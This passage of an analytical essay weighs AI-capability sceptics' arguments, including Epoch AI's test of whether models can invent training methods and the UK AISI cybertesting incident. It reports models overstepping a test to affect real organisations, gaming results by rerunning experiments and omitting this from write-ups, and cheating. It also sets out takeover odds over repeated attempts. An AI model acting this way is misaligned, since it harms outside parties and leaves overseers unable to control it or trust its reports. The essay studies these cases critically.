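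Some evidence supports this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their workplace, the research group Epoch AI. The tasks included graphic design and research planning. The best two models scored 65 per cent on average by the standards the group applies to people's work, although models were getting top marks on many ordinary benchmarks. AI has also had no large effect on total output or employment so far.

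However, adoption is fastest in the part of the economy that worries alignment researchers most, the AI companies themselves. They don't have to wait for hospitals or courts to change their procedures before using models to build better models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that most people he meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI. He has an interest in saying so, but METR also found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work at these companies. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit the economic effects but wouldn't necessarily slow the models' improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could therefore hold for most workplaces but not for the few that create the most risk.

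"AI as Normal Technology" recommends making society more resilient instead of trying to stop AI from spreading, which it argues would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Many of the controls it favours, such as auditing, monitoring and giving a program no more access than it needs, are useful whether change takes three years or thirty. If change comes faster than the paper predicts, the serious mistake would be having ruled out restrictions on the most dangerous systems.

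### Can models invent training methods?

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether models can do a whole AI research project alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how it worked:

1. They chose a recent training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The first two models they tested had never seen the paper about it.
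2. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, with no internet access, and asked for a new method that would beat a strong existing one.
3. They compared the improvement with the one that SDPO had achieved.

On a generous reading, Sol's method appeared to achieve 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but this fell to 15 per cent after accounting for how much it slowed training and excluding gains that broke the rules. The method also seemed to be copied from earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data apparently included information about SDPO, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not match the original.

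This is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce such a method on demand in mid-2026. But it comes from a single, successful target, and human researchers also have many ideas that fail and never become papers. A fair comparison would require knowing how often a person with the same computing budget and no knowledge of SDPO would invent something as good.

Models can also speed up research without inventing new methods, by writing the code and running the experiments while people supply the ideas. In a similar test by Prime Intellect, no model found a fundamentally new method, but newer models such as Fable 5 were much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have done.

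The test stops measuring invention once models have learned about SDPO, so the researchers, who plan to repeat the method, will need a new paper each time. In another project, which *Evaluations and Measurement* describes, the researchers recorded their predictions before the AI agents started, and reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Anyone who cites such results as a sign of a lasting limit could likewise record their predictions before the next round.

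### Harm without understanding

Searle's argument is about whether a machine understands, so it provides no reassurance about what the machine will do. For example, a computer virus can shut down a hospital without understanding anything.

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. A sceptic who thinks the model had no idea what it was doing can accept every detail of this. If the sceptic is right, there may even be more reason for caution, because the model's assurances that it will follow the rules would mean little.

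The argument from unreliability is harder to assess. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that models' unreliability protects people from an AI takeover for now, although he doesn't expect this to last. His argument is reasonable for a single attempt at a long plan. If a plan has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan works only about 8 per cent of the time. But if the model can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 55 per cent, and with 100 attempts it is over 99.9 per cent. Unreliability therefore gives lasting protection only if somebody notices the failed attempts and stops the model, and METR had doubts about this kind of monitoring.

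Unreliable models also cause harm without a takeover. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. A sceptic can fairly cite this as evidence that models are not ready to replace researchers. But companies also want to use models for safety research, where a misleading write-up could make a dangerous system look safe, so a capable model that can't be trusted to report its work accurately may be more worrying than one that simply fails.

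The same combination appears in commercial models. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol scored 88.8 on a test of command-line work, a record for a single model, while OpenAI says in its documentation that Sol sometimes cheats.

### Dismissing every sceptic

Marcus's wrong forecasts about scaling are a reason to give less weight to his next one, but they are no reason to distrust Narayanan on how companies adopt software, or Owen and Bye on an experiment they ran themselves. Alignment researchers who ignored everyone who says that AI can't do something, just because so many such predictions have failed, would be making the habitual pessimist's mistake in reverse.

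Rejecting all sceptical claims would also be inconsistent, because METR's main reason for thinking that July's models posed little risk was a sceptical claim about what they could do. Researchers who did so would have to conclude that the risk was already high, or find another reason to think it was low. METR did not think that Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training were a sufficient reason.
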